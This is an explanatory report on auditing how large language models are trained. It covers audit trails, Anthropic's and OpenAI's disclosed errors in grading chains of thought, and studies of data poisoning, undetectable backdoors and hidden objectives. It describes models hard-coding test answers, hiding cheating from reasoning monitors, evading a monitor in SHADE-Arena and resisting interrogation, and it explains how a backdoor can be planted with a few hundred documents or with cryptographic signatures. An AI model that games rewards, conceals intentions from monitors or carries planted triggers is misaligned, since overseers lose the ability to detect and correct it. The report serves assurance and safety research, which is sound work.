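# Auditing how large language models are trained, and the lack of independent assurance

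## What a training pipeline is and what an independent audit of it would check

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what should come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets these weights by repeatedly adjusting them in response to data. The training pipeline is the series of steps that turns data into a released model: collecting and filtering the data, pretraining, post-training, and choosing which version to release. An auditor uses records and other evidence to check whether the developer's statements about these steps are true, and sometimes whether the steps were wise.

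Developers make many such statements. With a new model they usually publish a system card, a document on the model's properties and risks that often includes a few paragraphs on training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares the system card to a company's financial statements. However, an outside accountant checks a listed company's statements before shareholders read them, whereas the reader of a system card normally has only the developer's word for what happened in training.

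### From raw data to a released model

The training data is text from web pages, books, computer code, licensed archives and, increasingly, other models. Before training, the developer filters out duplicates, junk, personal details or subjects the model should not learn. Each filter is a program with a threshold, and it will let some bad documents through and discard some good ones. The developer may also say that it removed the questions used in well-known tests. If those questions remain in the training data, which is called contamination, the model can score well on the tests from memory.

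In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a passage. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the fragment that actually follows more probable. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar and facts and gains much of its skill. A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Claims about this stage tend to concern the amount of text, the amount of computing power and the text's cutoff date.

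A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training shapes its behaviour, first with example conversations and then usually with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader can be a program that runs the model's code against tests, or a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Training also reinforces anything the grader rewards by mistake. Many current models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer may state that its graders never scored this reasoning, and that training therefore did not push the model to produce reasoning that merely looks good. Whether that is true depends on which text the software passed to each grader in every one of many training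 environments.

A training pipeline produces many models. Brundage and colleagues list checkpoints, post-training variants, internal research models, previews for partners and versions for a single customer. The developer picks one to sell. The claim that the test report covers this same model is a separate one, and it is easy to overlook.

The table below pairs typical claims with records that would support them. It draws on *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which sets out what a developer should log at each stage, and on Brundage and colleagues' catalogue of material an auditor could request.

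| Stage | Typical claim | Supporting record |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | The corpus came from these sources, and we removed this material | Sources, collection methods and licences; filter code and settings; the dataset versions before and after filtering |
| Pretraining | This dataset went in, with this much computing power | Training configuration, code version, run logs, chip-use records, checkpoint history |
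| Post-training | We rewarded this behaviour and did not reward that | Example and preference data, instructions to human raters, reward models, grader code, logs of what each grader received |
| Choice of release | We tested the version that we now sell | Fingerprint of the released checkpoint, test results for that checkpoint, signed approval with any exceptions |

Much of this material exists in some form, but Ojewale and colleagues describe it as scattered over experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, and some of it is never saved. They propose an audit trail, a single chronological log that records technical events, such as saving a checkpoint, alongside human decisions, such as who waived a rule and why. Each entry carries a hash, a short code computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. If someone later alters or deletes an entry, the hashes stop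 matching from that point on. The group wrote a small software library to show that this works when an organisation fine-tunes (trains further) an existing model. This is not evidence that large developers keep such logs.

The chain protects an entry only once it is written, so it does not reveal entries that were false from the start or runs that nobody logged. An auditor therefore needs something to check the log against. One option is what Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting, which compares the chip time used by the logged runs with the chip time the company's hardware delivered. A large unexplained difference could mean there were training runs that the auditor has not seen. Brundage and colleagues add that this is hard to do well, and that less thorough audits will have to take the company's figures on trust.

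### Assurance, and who can provide it

*Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) defines assurance as the level of confidence that one can justify. A hospital may feel sure of a famous developer's model, and may be right, but it has assurance only if somebody has examined evidence for the claim it relies on.

An audit is one way of producing assurance. Brundage and colleagues use a definition in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to establish that its information is accurate or that it meets applicable standards. This work includes verification, which confirms specific claims, such as how much computing power a training run used, and evaluation, which measures or analyses properties, such as how often a model gives dangerous advice.

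An auditor can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be false. "We filtered harmful content" barely meets this standard, since removing a single document would make it true. A much more useful claim is that a named filter, at a stated threshold, ran over an entire dataset with a given hash. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside work on AI has so far been mostly measurement, partly because developers' safety claims have been too vague to verify.

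The developer's own staff are in the best position to inspect the training pipeline, because they can open the data, rerun a filter and ask the colleague who wrote it. But they also work for the company whose launch date may depend on what they find. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, by Apollo Research, which itself evaluates AI systems, raises the possibility that internal auditors go easy on colleagues to avoid slowing them down. Brundage and colleagues cite the example of Boeing, which itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests in this work, and 39% reported undue pressure from management. Two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues therefore do not count a company's internal audit department as independent, even if it has some distance from the product teams.

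By contrast, a customer such as a hospital has every reason to want the truth about a model that drafts its visit notes, but it usually sees only the model's output. It can test the model on its own cases, which nobody else has, but it cannot inspect the training data or find out what the graders rewarded.

An independent audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone who neither built the model nor depends on its developer. Not depending on the developer is the harder condition to meet. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. In AI, access can create a similar dependence, since an evaluator who publishes unwelcome findings may not get to see the next model. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company and payment not to depend on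 the result, but they concede that an auditor might still hope for the next contract.

### Process evidence and product evidence

Process evidence, such as data records, training logs and approvals, concerns how the developer made a model. Product evidence comes from testing the finished model. Long before language models existed, engineers argued over which was more valuable, mostly for software in aircraft and power stations.

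Process evidence alone cannot show that a model is good, because a developer could keep perfect records of a training run that produced a bad one. Habli and colleagues stress that a good process does not necessarily yield a good product, and they cite an assessment that found no support for the assumption that more demanding development processes produce software with lower failure rates.

Testing also has limits. Habli and colleagues quote a 1991 calculation that it would take 114,155 years of testing, which is a billion hours, to establish a failure rate below one in a billion hours. Nobody expects a note-drafting assistant to be that reliable, but even modest reliability takes many tests to establish. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true failure rate *p* is the value that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or roughly 3/*n*. After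 10,000 flawless drafts, the true rate could therefore still be about 300 bad drafts in a million. Even this bound holds only if the tests resemble the cases the model will later handle. They do not if the model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, unless the tester happens to include that trigger.

Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both kinds of evidence, according to *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* (Guerra and Sheridan, 2014). The operator of a plant must demonstrate "production excellence", meaning sound design practice, quality assurance and thorough testing. Separately, a team independent of the supplier must assess the system's "fitness for purpose", checking the production process as well as the finished software. The more reliable the plant needs the system to be, the more thorough both the demonstration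 and the assessment must be.

Fitness for purpose means that a model is good and safe enough for one stated use under stated conditions. It depends as much on the setting as on the model. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a health system adopts an assistant that drafts visit summaries, and months later finds that patients with abnormal laboratory results received late follow-up. The assistant might have been fit for clinicians who read every draft closely but unfit for those who accept drafts almost unchanged. To find out, reviewers need to know which version was running, with what settings, how often clinicians edited its text, and how well the training data covered each clinical field. The health system can collect some of this itself, but it depends on the vendor for information about the training data.

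Product evidence also needs a minimum of process evidence. Guerra and Sheridan describe instrument makers that did not keep orderly track of versions. Their good test results lost their value as evidence because nobody could match them to the right version of the instrument. Language models behind an online interface raise the same difficulty. Brundage and colleagues list practical problems for outside evaluators, including developers that update a model during an evaluation or switch to a weaker or compressed version at busy times without notice.

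The documents a vendor may show a buyer are therefore not interchangeable. A test report shows how one version behaved on one set of inputs. A management-system certificate, such as ISO 27001 for information security, shows that a certifier found certain procedures in place at an organisation. An audit of a training run would establish whether the run used the data, rewards and settings the developer states. A company could hold the certificate and its model could pass the tests even if a filter had skipped half the dataset.

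Older fields routinely distinguish between kinds of checks. The international vocabulary standard that NIST, the US standards agency, reproduces in its lexicon lists testing, inspection, verification and certification as separate activities. *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs*, a paper on off-the-shelf digital devices in nuclear plants, treats a certificate as indirect evidence of how the maker developed a device, and a review of the development records as direct evidence.

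### Audits of training as a separate kind

Apollo Research classifies AI audits by where they act in the causal chain from a company's decisions to an AI system's effects on the world. System evaluations examine what a model can do and tends to do. Deployment audits assess who should get access to it, and with what tools. Security audits test the protection against theft and misuse, and governance audits examine the institutions involved, including auditors.

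Training design audits, a separate category, cover the content of the training data, the design of the training experiment, and "effective compute". The design includes data selection and filtering, the model's architecture, the hardware, the training algorithms, the safety procedures, and what the model has access to during training. Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of learning, so a company with better algorithms can get a more capable model from the same chips.

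Apollo Research also proposes that auditors could assess a training design before the run starts and advise against it, so that a dangerous model is never created. This requires forecasting what a planned run will produce, which is far less settled than checking whether a log matches a company's statement. Checking claims has to come first in any case, because approving a design is of little use if nobody can tell whether the company followed it.

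In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that outside evaluators "rarely — if ever" received training data or even basic training documentation. Most evaluators tested models through the same interface as ordinary users. The deepest pilots the group knew of also gave evaluators some internal documents, access to chains of thought, model variants with few safeguards, one staff interview and private assurances from the company on specific points. Several members of the group know first-hand what access evaluators get because they work for organisations that carry out such evaluations, though those organisations would also gain from more demand for them.

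The obstacles to such an audit are partly commercial and partly technical. Developers treat their data and methods as trade secrets, and privacy law restricts the sharing of some datasets. Audits are also expensive. Brundage and colleagues guess, "with very high uncertainty", that a limited examination of one system would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and continuous access several million dollars a year. An auditor cannot simply repeat a training run and compare the results, because a run is expensive and the same recipe seldom gives exactly the same weights on different hardware. No generally accepted criteria specify in enough detail what a training record must contain. Until recently no law required developers to admit outside auditors, so each examination needed the developer's consent, and the developer often had to approve what the auditor could publish.

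## Training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI that only the developers could find

Anthropic and OpenAI both meant to keep their models' chains of thought away from the graders that set rewards in reinforcement learning. In the spring of 2026, each company disclosed that its training software had passed this reasoning to some graders anyway, including when training models that customers were already using. The direct evidence was in records of what each grader received, which only the companies hold.

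### Why a grader should not read the reasoning

Suppose a model has to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. It fails to find the fault, writes in its chain of thought that it will hard-code the expected answers, and does so. An engineer who reads the reasoning can detect the cheating, and so can a monitor, a second model that scans the reasoning for such statements. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that reading its reasoning reveals misbehaviour.

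If the grader also reads the reasoning and takes off points when the model writes that it is cheating, training will reinforce both honest attempts and attempts in which the model cheats without saying so. When honest solutions are hard to find, the developer may end up with a model that cheats as often as before but no longer mentions it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, warns that supervising the chain of thought can distort safety evaluations even when the training tasks look quite different from the evaluations.

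Reasoning text is an imperfect source even without such errors. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text is a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. It relies on the weaker claim that if a subject does not appear in the text, the model is probably not working through that subject in many steps, because it would have to do so without writing down intermediate results. In one test of this claim, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, which suggests that the wording carried no hidden code, at least in mathematics.

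Anthropic also knew of exceptions to the rule against training on the reasoning. Some filters that selected example conversations for post-training could read the chain of thought. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of older models, which had learned from still older ones. Some of the earliest models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

### Errors in successive Anthropic models

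Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control potentially untrustworthy AI systems, described three incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026). "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. The earliest incident concerned Claude Opus 4 and seems to have been caused by unclear priorities about whether to avoid training on this reasoning at all. Redwood credits Anthropic and METR, an outside evaluator, with clarifying this.

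Anthropic found the next error, a software error in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, and reported it in that model's system card. It exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes (an episode is one attempt at one task), most of them near the end of training. Redwood Research thinks, though, that late episodes may influence a model's behaviour disproportionately.

Anthropic disclosed a much larger error on 7 April 2026. Reward code had been able to read the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Anthropic said the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 had been on sale since February, so customers had used an affected model for about two months before they could learn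 of the error. Mythos Preview was available only to selected customers, but Anthropic's staff were using it heavily.

Redwood's main criticism is that Anthropic found one leak in Opus 4.6 but missed a far larger one in the same model. Redwood argues that the smaller error should have led the company to rework its process, at least for this specific fault. It also notes that Anthropic's risk reports do not depend much on reading the chain of thought, and it does not consider the incidents typical of how carefully the company carries out the more central parts of its safety plan. Anthropic concluded that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

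The next two models had the same problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), a commentary on the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, reports that it affected 7.8% of that model's episodes. On 28 May, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that technical errors had again led to accidental supervision of the reasoning, in roughly 0.1% of episodes.

Mowshowitz also counts Claude Opus 4.5 among the affected models, whereas Anthropic's April report names only Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) had added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it still did not train on the chain of thought, a claim customers had no means of checking. If Mowshowitz's list is right, that claim was wrong when Anthropic made it, presumably in good faith.

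Anthropic says it does not know whether the 8% error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. Readers debated this under the forum copy of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*. One argued that the reasoning could not have affected the score on an office task, because the grader checks only whether the model completed the task. Another replied that a reward model may also apply general rules of conduct, and would then lower the score for a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic's account at least partly supports the second reader. The company says the code that received the reasoning sometimes included models that predict people's preferences, and accepts that this would have put some training pressure on the reasoning.

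Tests of the finished models give only limited evidence of the training error's effects. In SHADE-Arena, a test of secret-keeping, a model receives a hidden side task and a monitor tries to catch it. In runs with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview completed the side task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic interprets this as a modest but notable gain in the model's control over what its reasoning contains. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, and Opus 4.6 scored much lower despite being trained with the same error, so the rise cannot be attributed to the error.

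Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 offer a better comparison because the share of affected episodes fell from 7.8% to 0.1% between them. Anthropic found that the two models had roughly comparable rates of undetected success on SHADE-Arena. This is mildly reassuring about the harm, although other differences between the models could mask a small effect. It also means that an outside tester with access to both finished models could not have used this result to tell which one had the heavily exposed reasoning.

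### OpenAI's evidence that little harm was done

OpenAI found its own error by building a program that detects when a grader can see a model's reasoning, and running it on past training runs. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a news post on the community site Skool, the company published its findings on 7 May 2026. The post lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI had already released these models, and the error had persisted through several releases.

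A few weeks earlier, in its post on Anthropic, Redwood had praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping training pressure off its models' reasoning. Redwood's researchers specialise in this problem and had heard that people at OpenAI were working hard on it, but they still got it wrong because they lacked the relevant records.

OpenAI then gave Redwood Research a draft of its findings before publication and changed the text in response to criticism. Redwood's resulting paper, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes in GPT-5.4 Thinking.

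OpenAI first compared the scores of graders that could read the reasoning with those of graders that could not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two "blind" graders with slightly different instructions, so access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect. OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, a measure from its earlier paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, and found it fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

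Finally, OpenAI described experiments in which it trained models with graders that responded to the reasoning. This training, in various amounts, did not change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models did.

Redwood Research mostly agreed. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern Redwood's reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. It ruled out a huge, easily measurable effect, which had been plausible beforehand.

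What remained was the possibility of a narrow effect. Redwood's example runs as follows. In 0.1% of the affected trajectories, the model's reasoning mentions that it has power-seeking goals. The grader gives a worse score in exactly those cases and ignores the reasoning everywhere else. Over the course of training, the model stops mentioning these goals but keeps them. The cases that do the damage make up 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 in every million trajectories. (The review prints a figure ten times higher, which does not follow from its inputs.)

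Neither of OpenAI's main measurements would detect this. Two blind graders with different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, so a disagreement of 1% or less would be too small to distinguish from that noise. The monitorability score would stay the same because the rest of the reasoning had not changed. The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the error had suppressed this sort of evidence, and thought that such a model would probably still reveal itself in its reasoning if it tried to do something damaging. However, developers would lose early evidence that its goals were bad, and the fault could spread to later models that learned from its output.

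Whether such weak pressure could change a model depends on how much training there was. In the reviewer's rule of thumb, *r* is the standard deviation in scores due to the reasoning, divided by the overall standard deviation in scores. Training on *N* trajectories should change the reasoning about as much as training on *r* × *N* trajectories scored only on the reasoning. If *r* is one in 10,000, a billion trajectories would have about the same effect as 100,000 scored only on the reasoning. This approximation holds for the simplest training algorithms with small steps, and the reviewer knew of no strong evidence against it.

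Redwood asked for a direct measurement of *r*, but OpenAI did not publish one. OpenAI also withheld the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive, so Redwood had to guess. If the run comprised ten trillion tokens (fragments of text), 1.5% of them would be 150 billion. If the reasoning altered the score in 1% of those, 1.5 billion tokens would have carried some pressure. That might exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly reasoning becomes unreliable. OpenAI's experiments partly address this concern, but they measured other properties. Nobody has shown that rare mentions of bad goals fade as slowly as a confident tone develops.

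OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they considered the power-seeking scenario unlikely but could not share the reason. They may have a good one, since employees, or models that scan for anomalies, could have read enough trajectories to notice if even one affected case in a thousand mentioned such goals. Outside readers have to decide how far to trust the staff, and the reviewer's verdict on OpenAI's post depended on that decision. Assuming that every gap would resolve in OpenAI's favour, the post looked very reasonable. On the published evidence alone, it looked somewhat weaker. For a reader who assumes that OpenAI would select its evidence to reassure, it was "absolutely not convincing". Redwood does not accuse OpenAI of doing this, but an auditor has to allow for the possibility, as does a buyer whose patients or customers a mistake would harm.

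Even if an auditor correctly confirmed that no grader ever read a model's chain of thought, the chain of thought might still be a poor guide to what the model will do. Redwood Research suspects that accidental grading matters less than other influences on the reasoning. Developers train new models on the output of old ones, which can pass on the habit of leaving things out, and rewards for a presentable final answer can also affect the reasoning that precedes it.

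### How many checks would have found the errors

In its post on Anthropic, Redwood Research estimates that one person should have been able to notice the large error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours. The person would draw 100 episodes at random and read exactly what the software passed to the grader in each.

If a share *f* of all episodes is faulty, *n* independent random checks all miss the fault with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, just as in tests of a finished model. For *f* = 8% and *n* = 100, the chance of finding at least one faulty episode is 1 − 0.92^100, or about 99.98%. The same formula gives the number of checks needed for any chosen level of confidence.

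| Error | Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 checks find at least one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 305 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 9.5% | about 4,600 |
| Opus 4.6, late error | under 0.01% | under 1% | over 46,000 |

A modest manual check could therefore easily have found the large error at Anthropic. It could have found the late error in Opus 4.6 only if the inspector had a reason to concentrate on the end of the run. If all the faulty episodes had fallen in the final hundredth of training, they would have made up as much as 1% of that stretch, and about 460 checks there would have given a 99% chance of finding one. Redwood suggests paying special attention to such influential parts of training.

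These figures assume a random sample of the whole run. An inspector who looks only at coding tasks will never find a fault in office tasks, however many episodes they read. A representative sample also can't be drawn before the run has happened. Redwood concedes that the check might have come too late for the first affected model, though in time for the next.

The inspector must also know what to look for. An inspector who checks 100 episodes and overlooks half of the faulty ones still has a 98% chance of catching an error that affects 8% of episodes, but has no chance of catching exposed reasoning without knowing that it is a fault. Anthropic had inspected its training tasks for another purpose. For its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, the company gave Claude Opus 4.5 its full training codebase and details of every reinforcement learning environment (a task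 with its grader). Opus 4.5 had to score each environment from 0 to 100 for incentives to seek power. No score exceeded 18, though the scoring failed to run on a small minority of environments. This inspection was far wider than a sample of 100 and included the model with the leak, but the instructions covered goals and rewards, not whether the grader could read the chain of thought.

Developers can automate much of the checking. Redwood Research proposes altering only the chain of thought in a random episode and seeing whether the score changes by more than its normal variation. A commenter on the forum copy of the post noted that software teams routinely run similar automated tests before deploying new code. The test will usually miss a grader that receives the reasoning but reacts to it in only one case out of a hundred, so it is safer to inspect the grader's input as well. Redwood estimated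 that a process that catches faulty environments fairly reliably before training would take a couple of weeks of one person's work.

### An audit team inside the company

Nobody made this check, although it would have taken little effort. Redwood's explanation, which it labels wild speculation, is that many groups were building environments in parallel, any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and no one was responsible for making sure that none did. This is a familiar problem in large organisations. Banks and many listed companies deal with it through internal auditors, employees who examine the work of other departments and report to the board of directors, so that the managers they examine cannot quietly set their findings aside.

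An AI company could set up the same thing for its training pipeline. For each statement the company plans to publish about training, such as "no grader reads the chain of thought", the auditors would ask which records would prove it false. They would draw their own samples from the logs. Where engineers already run an automatic detector, as they now do at OpenAI, the auditors could plant a faulty environment and see whether the detector catches it. They would also follow up earlier faults. After the small error in Opus 4.6, for example, the obvious next step was to search the rest of the run for the same error.

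Unlike Redwood, an internal audit team would know how much reinforcement learning a run involved and could read the trajectories to find out whether a model had ever mentioned power-seeking goals. Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team already receives the passages that the company removes from its public risk reports, and comments on whether the removals are appropriate. An audit team would need wider powers, including the right to open any training log without the consent of the team that produced it.

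Internal auditors are not independent of the company, and reporting to the board gives them little protection when the board wants the launch. Their signature would therefore do little to reassure a reader who suspects OpenAI of selective reporting, since the company would choose both the auditors and which of their findings to publish. They also could not determine by inspection how much exposure it takes to make a model's reasoning unreliable, which is an open research question.

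Their work would, however, make an outside audit much faster. An outsider who had to start with scattered logs and undocumented graders might spend months working out what to sample. With a complete index of environments and a record of the internal checks, the same person could draw 56 fresh episodes and have a 99% chance of catching an error the size of the one in Mythos Preview, provided the company had not left any training runs out of the index.

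## Poisoned data and hidden objectives: what tests of a finished model can miss

A buyer could object that training records are unnecessary if the finished model passes enough good tests. A hospital wants accurate visit notes regardless of how the model was trained, and tests did not clearly detect any effect from the training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The argument is weakest for behaviour, such as a backdoor, that appears only under rare conditions. Researchers have planted such behaviour in models and then looked for it, to measure how hard it is to find.

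### A few hundred documents in a large corpus

In data poisoning, an attacker adds documents to the training data to change what the model learns. Much of this data comes from public web pages, so the attacker may need no contact with the developer. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Large models looked fairly safe under that assumption, because poisoning a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens would mean planting hundreds of millions of them.

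Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The documents taught the models a simple backdoor, which was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

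The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked about equally well at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

The group found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor. The model's scores on standard language tests also stayed about the same, so a buyer comparing benchmark results would not have noticed the backdoor.

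More testing would not have helped much either. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible triggers, and a tester who tries a million of them has a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one.

The experiments do not show that an outsider can poison a commercial model in this way. Souly and colleagues did not put their models through realistic post-training, which might remove the backdoor. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. The planted behaviours were also simple, and training a model to sabotage particular tasks might take many more poisoned examples.

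The poison would have been hard to find even with access to the training data. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the corpus of the 13-billion-parameter model holds about 260 million documents, and roughly one in a million is poisoned. An inspector would need to read about 4.8 million randomly chosen documents for a 99% chance of seeing one. A program could scan the entire corpus for gibberish, but only if someone had thought to look for it, and an attacker could choose something less conspicuous.

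### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Someone who controls training can do more than someone who edits web pages. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a classifier, a model that in this case approves or refuses loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back. The company wants a secret way to get any application approved, for instance by changing the last few digits of the amount requested.

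Honest training produces a classifier *h* that answers either +1 or −1. The dishonest company delivers a different classifier, *h̃*, and keeps a secret key that lets it turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x′* such that *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell *h̃* from *h*. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

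The theorem covers every procedure for training a classifier, provided the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The proof uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a component that treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and overrides the normal answer if the signature is valid. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which *h̃* and *h* differ, so running more tests makes no practical difference. The bank also cannot count on further training to remove the backdoor, because the company can build the network so that the usual updates leave it unchanged.

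A tester who can open the model might notice the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also prove a stronger version, in which the tester sees all the weights and the training data and still cannot tell whether there is a backdoor. This version holds only for two simple types of network with a single hidden layer. One of them, the random Fourier feature model, has the form

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *wᵢ* cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*)) ).

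Honest training draws the vectors *gᵢ* and the shifts *bᵢ* at random and learns only the weights *wᵢ*. The dishonest company draws *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden direction. Adding the secret key to an input then flips the sign of the cosines, which flips the answer. Telling the rigged draws from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof for the other type, random ReLU networks, relies on how hard it is to find a faint planted pattern in random data. The group leaves open whether the stronger version extends to other training methods and does not cover the far deeper networks of language models.

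The stronger version also shows a limit of process evidence. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so an auditor who checks only the code and the data will find nothing wrong. To rule out this tampering, the auditor would need to supply the random numbers or verify where they came from.

### Searching for a planted objective

Few planted faults are as well hidden as these, and auditors often have more information than the tester in the theorem. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported an auditing game, in which one group deliberately trains a fault into a model and other groups try to find it without being told what it is. The model's hidden objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that predict which answers people prefer.

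*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model acquired this objective. It first trained on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rating answers higher for recommending films or including needless decimal places. Further training rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases and for hiding this.

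Three of the four teams found the objective. These three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The successful teams searched the training data, examined the model's internal activity and prompted it in unusual ways. Because only one team had restricted access, the game cannot show how much of the difference was due to access rather than skill or luck.

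An AI agent can play the same game many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity and for searching the training data were key to finding the objective. Anthropic developed the agent on this game, so it may do worse on others.

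Questioning alone can fail to reveal a model's hidden objective. The replication by Sheshadri and colleagues used Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. After training to resist interrogation, it almost never revealed its objective, even when the questioner already knew it. Two tricks had exposed the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but neither worked on the replica. One was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation.

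*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later covered a wider range of faults, using 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and cheating on coding tests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training to discourage the models from confessing. An AI agent investigated each model and then made up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent was right in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and 58% using the best tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that read the model's internal activity were less successful than this one, so deeper access did not necessarily give better results. None of the tools gave the agent the training data.

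The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. An auditor of a commercial model cannot know in advance which group the model resembles.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) audited models both by testing them and by reading their training data. They trained the models to favour one politician in harmful ways when a conversation met a particular condition. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that did not. The tests used five questioning techniques, with 30 attempts each per model. An auditor who did not know which politician a model favoured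 never uncovered the loyalty, even when the auditor knew the condition. When the auditor knew the politician, the highest success rate on any model was 17%.

Reading the training data worked better. A small AI model rated 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, it gave seven conversations the highest rating, five of them poisoned. At 3.125%, it gave three the highest rating, one of them poisoned. These numbers are small, but a single correct warning could start an investigation. However, the poison was easy to recognise because it openly showed the harmful behaviour, and even the lower share was thousands of times larger than the poisoned share in Souly's 13-billion-parameter model.

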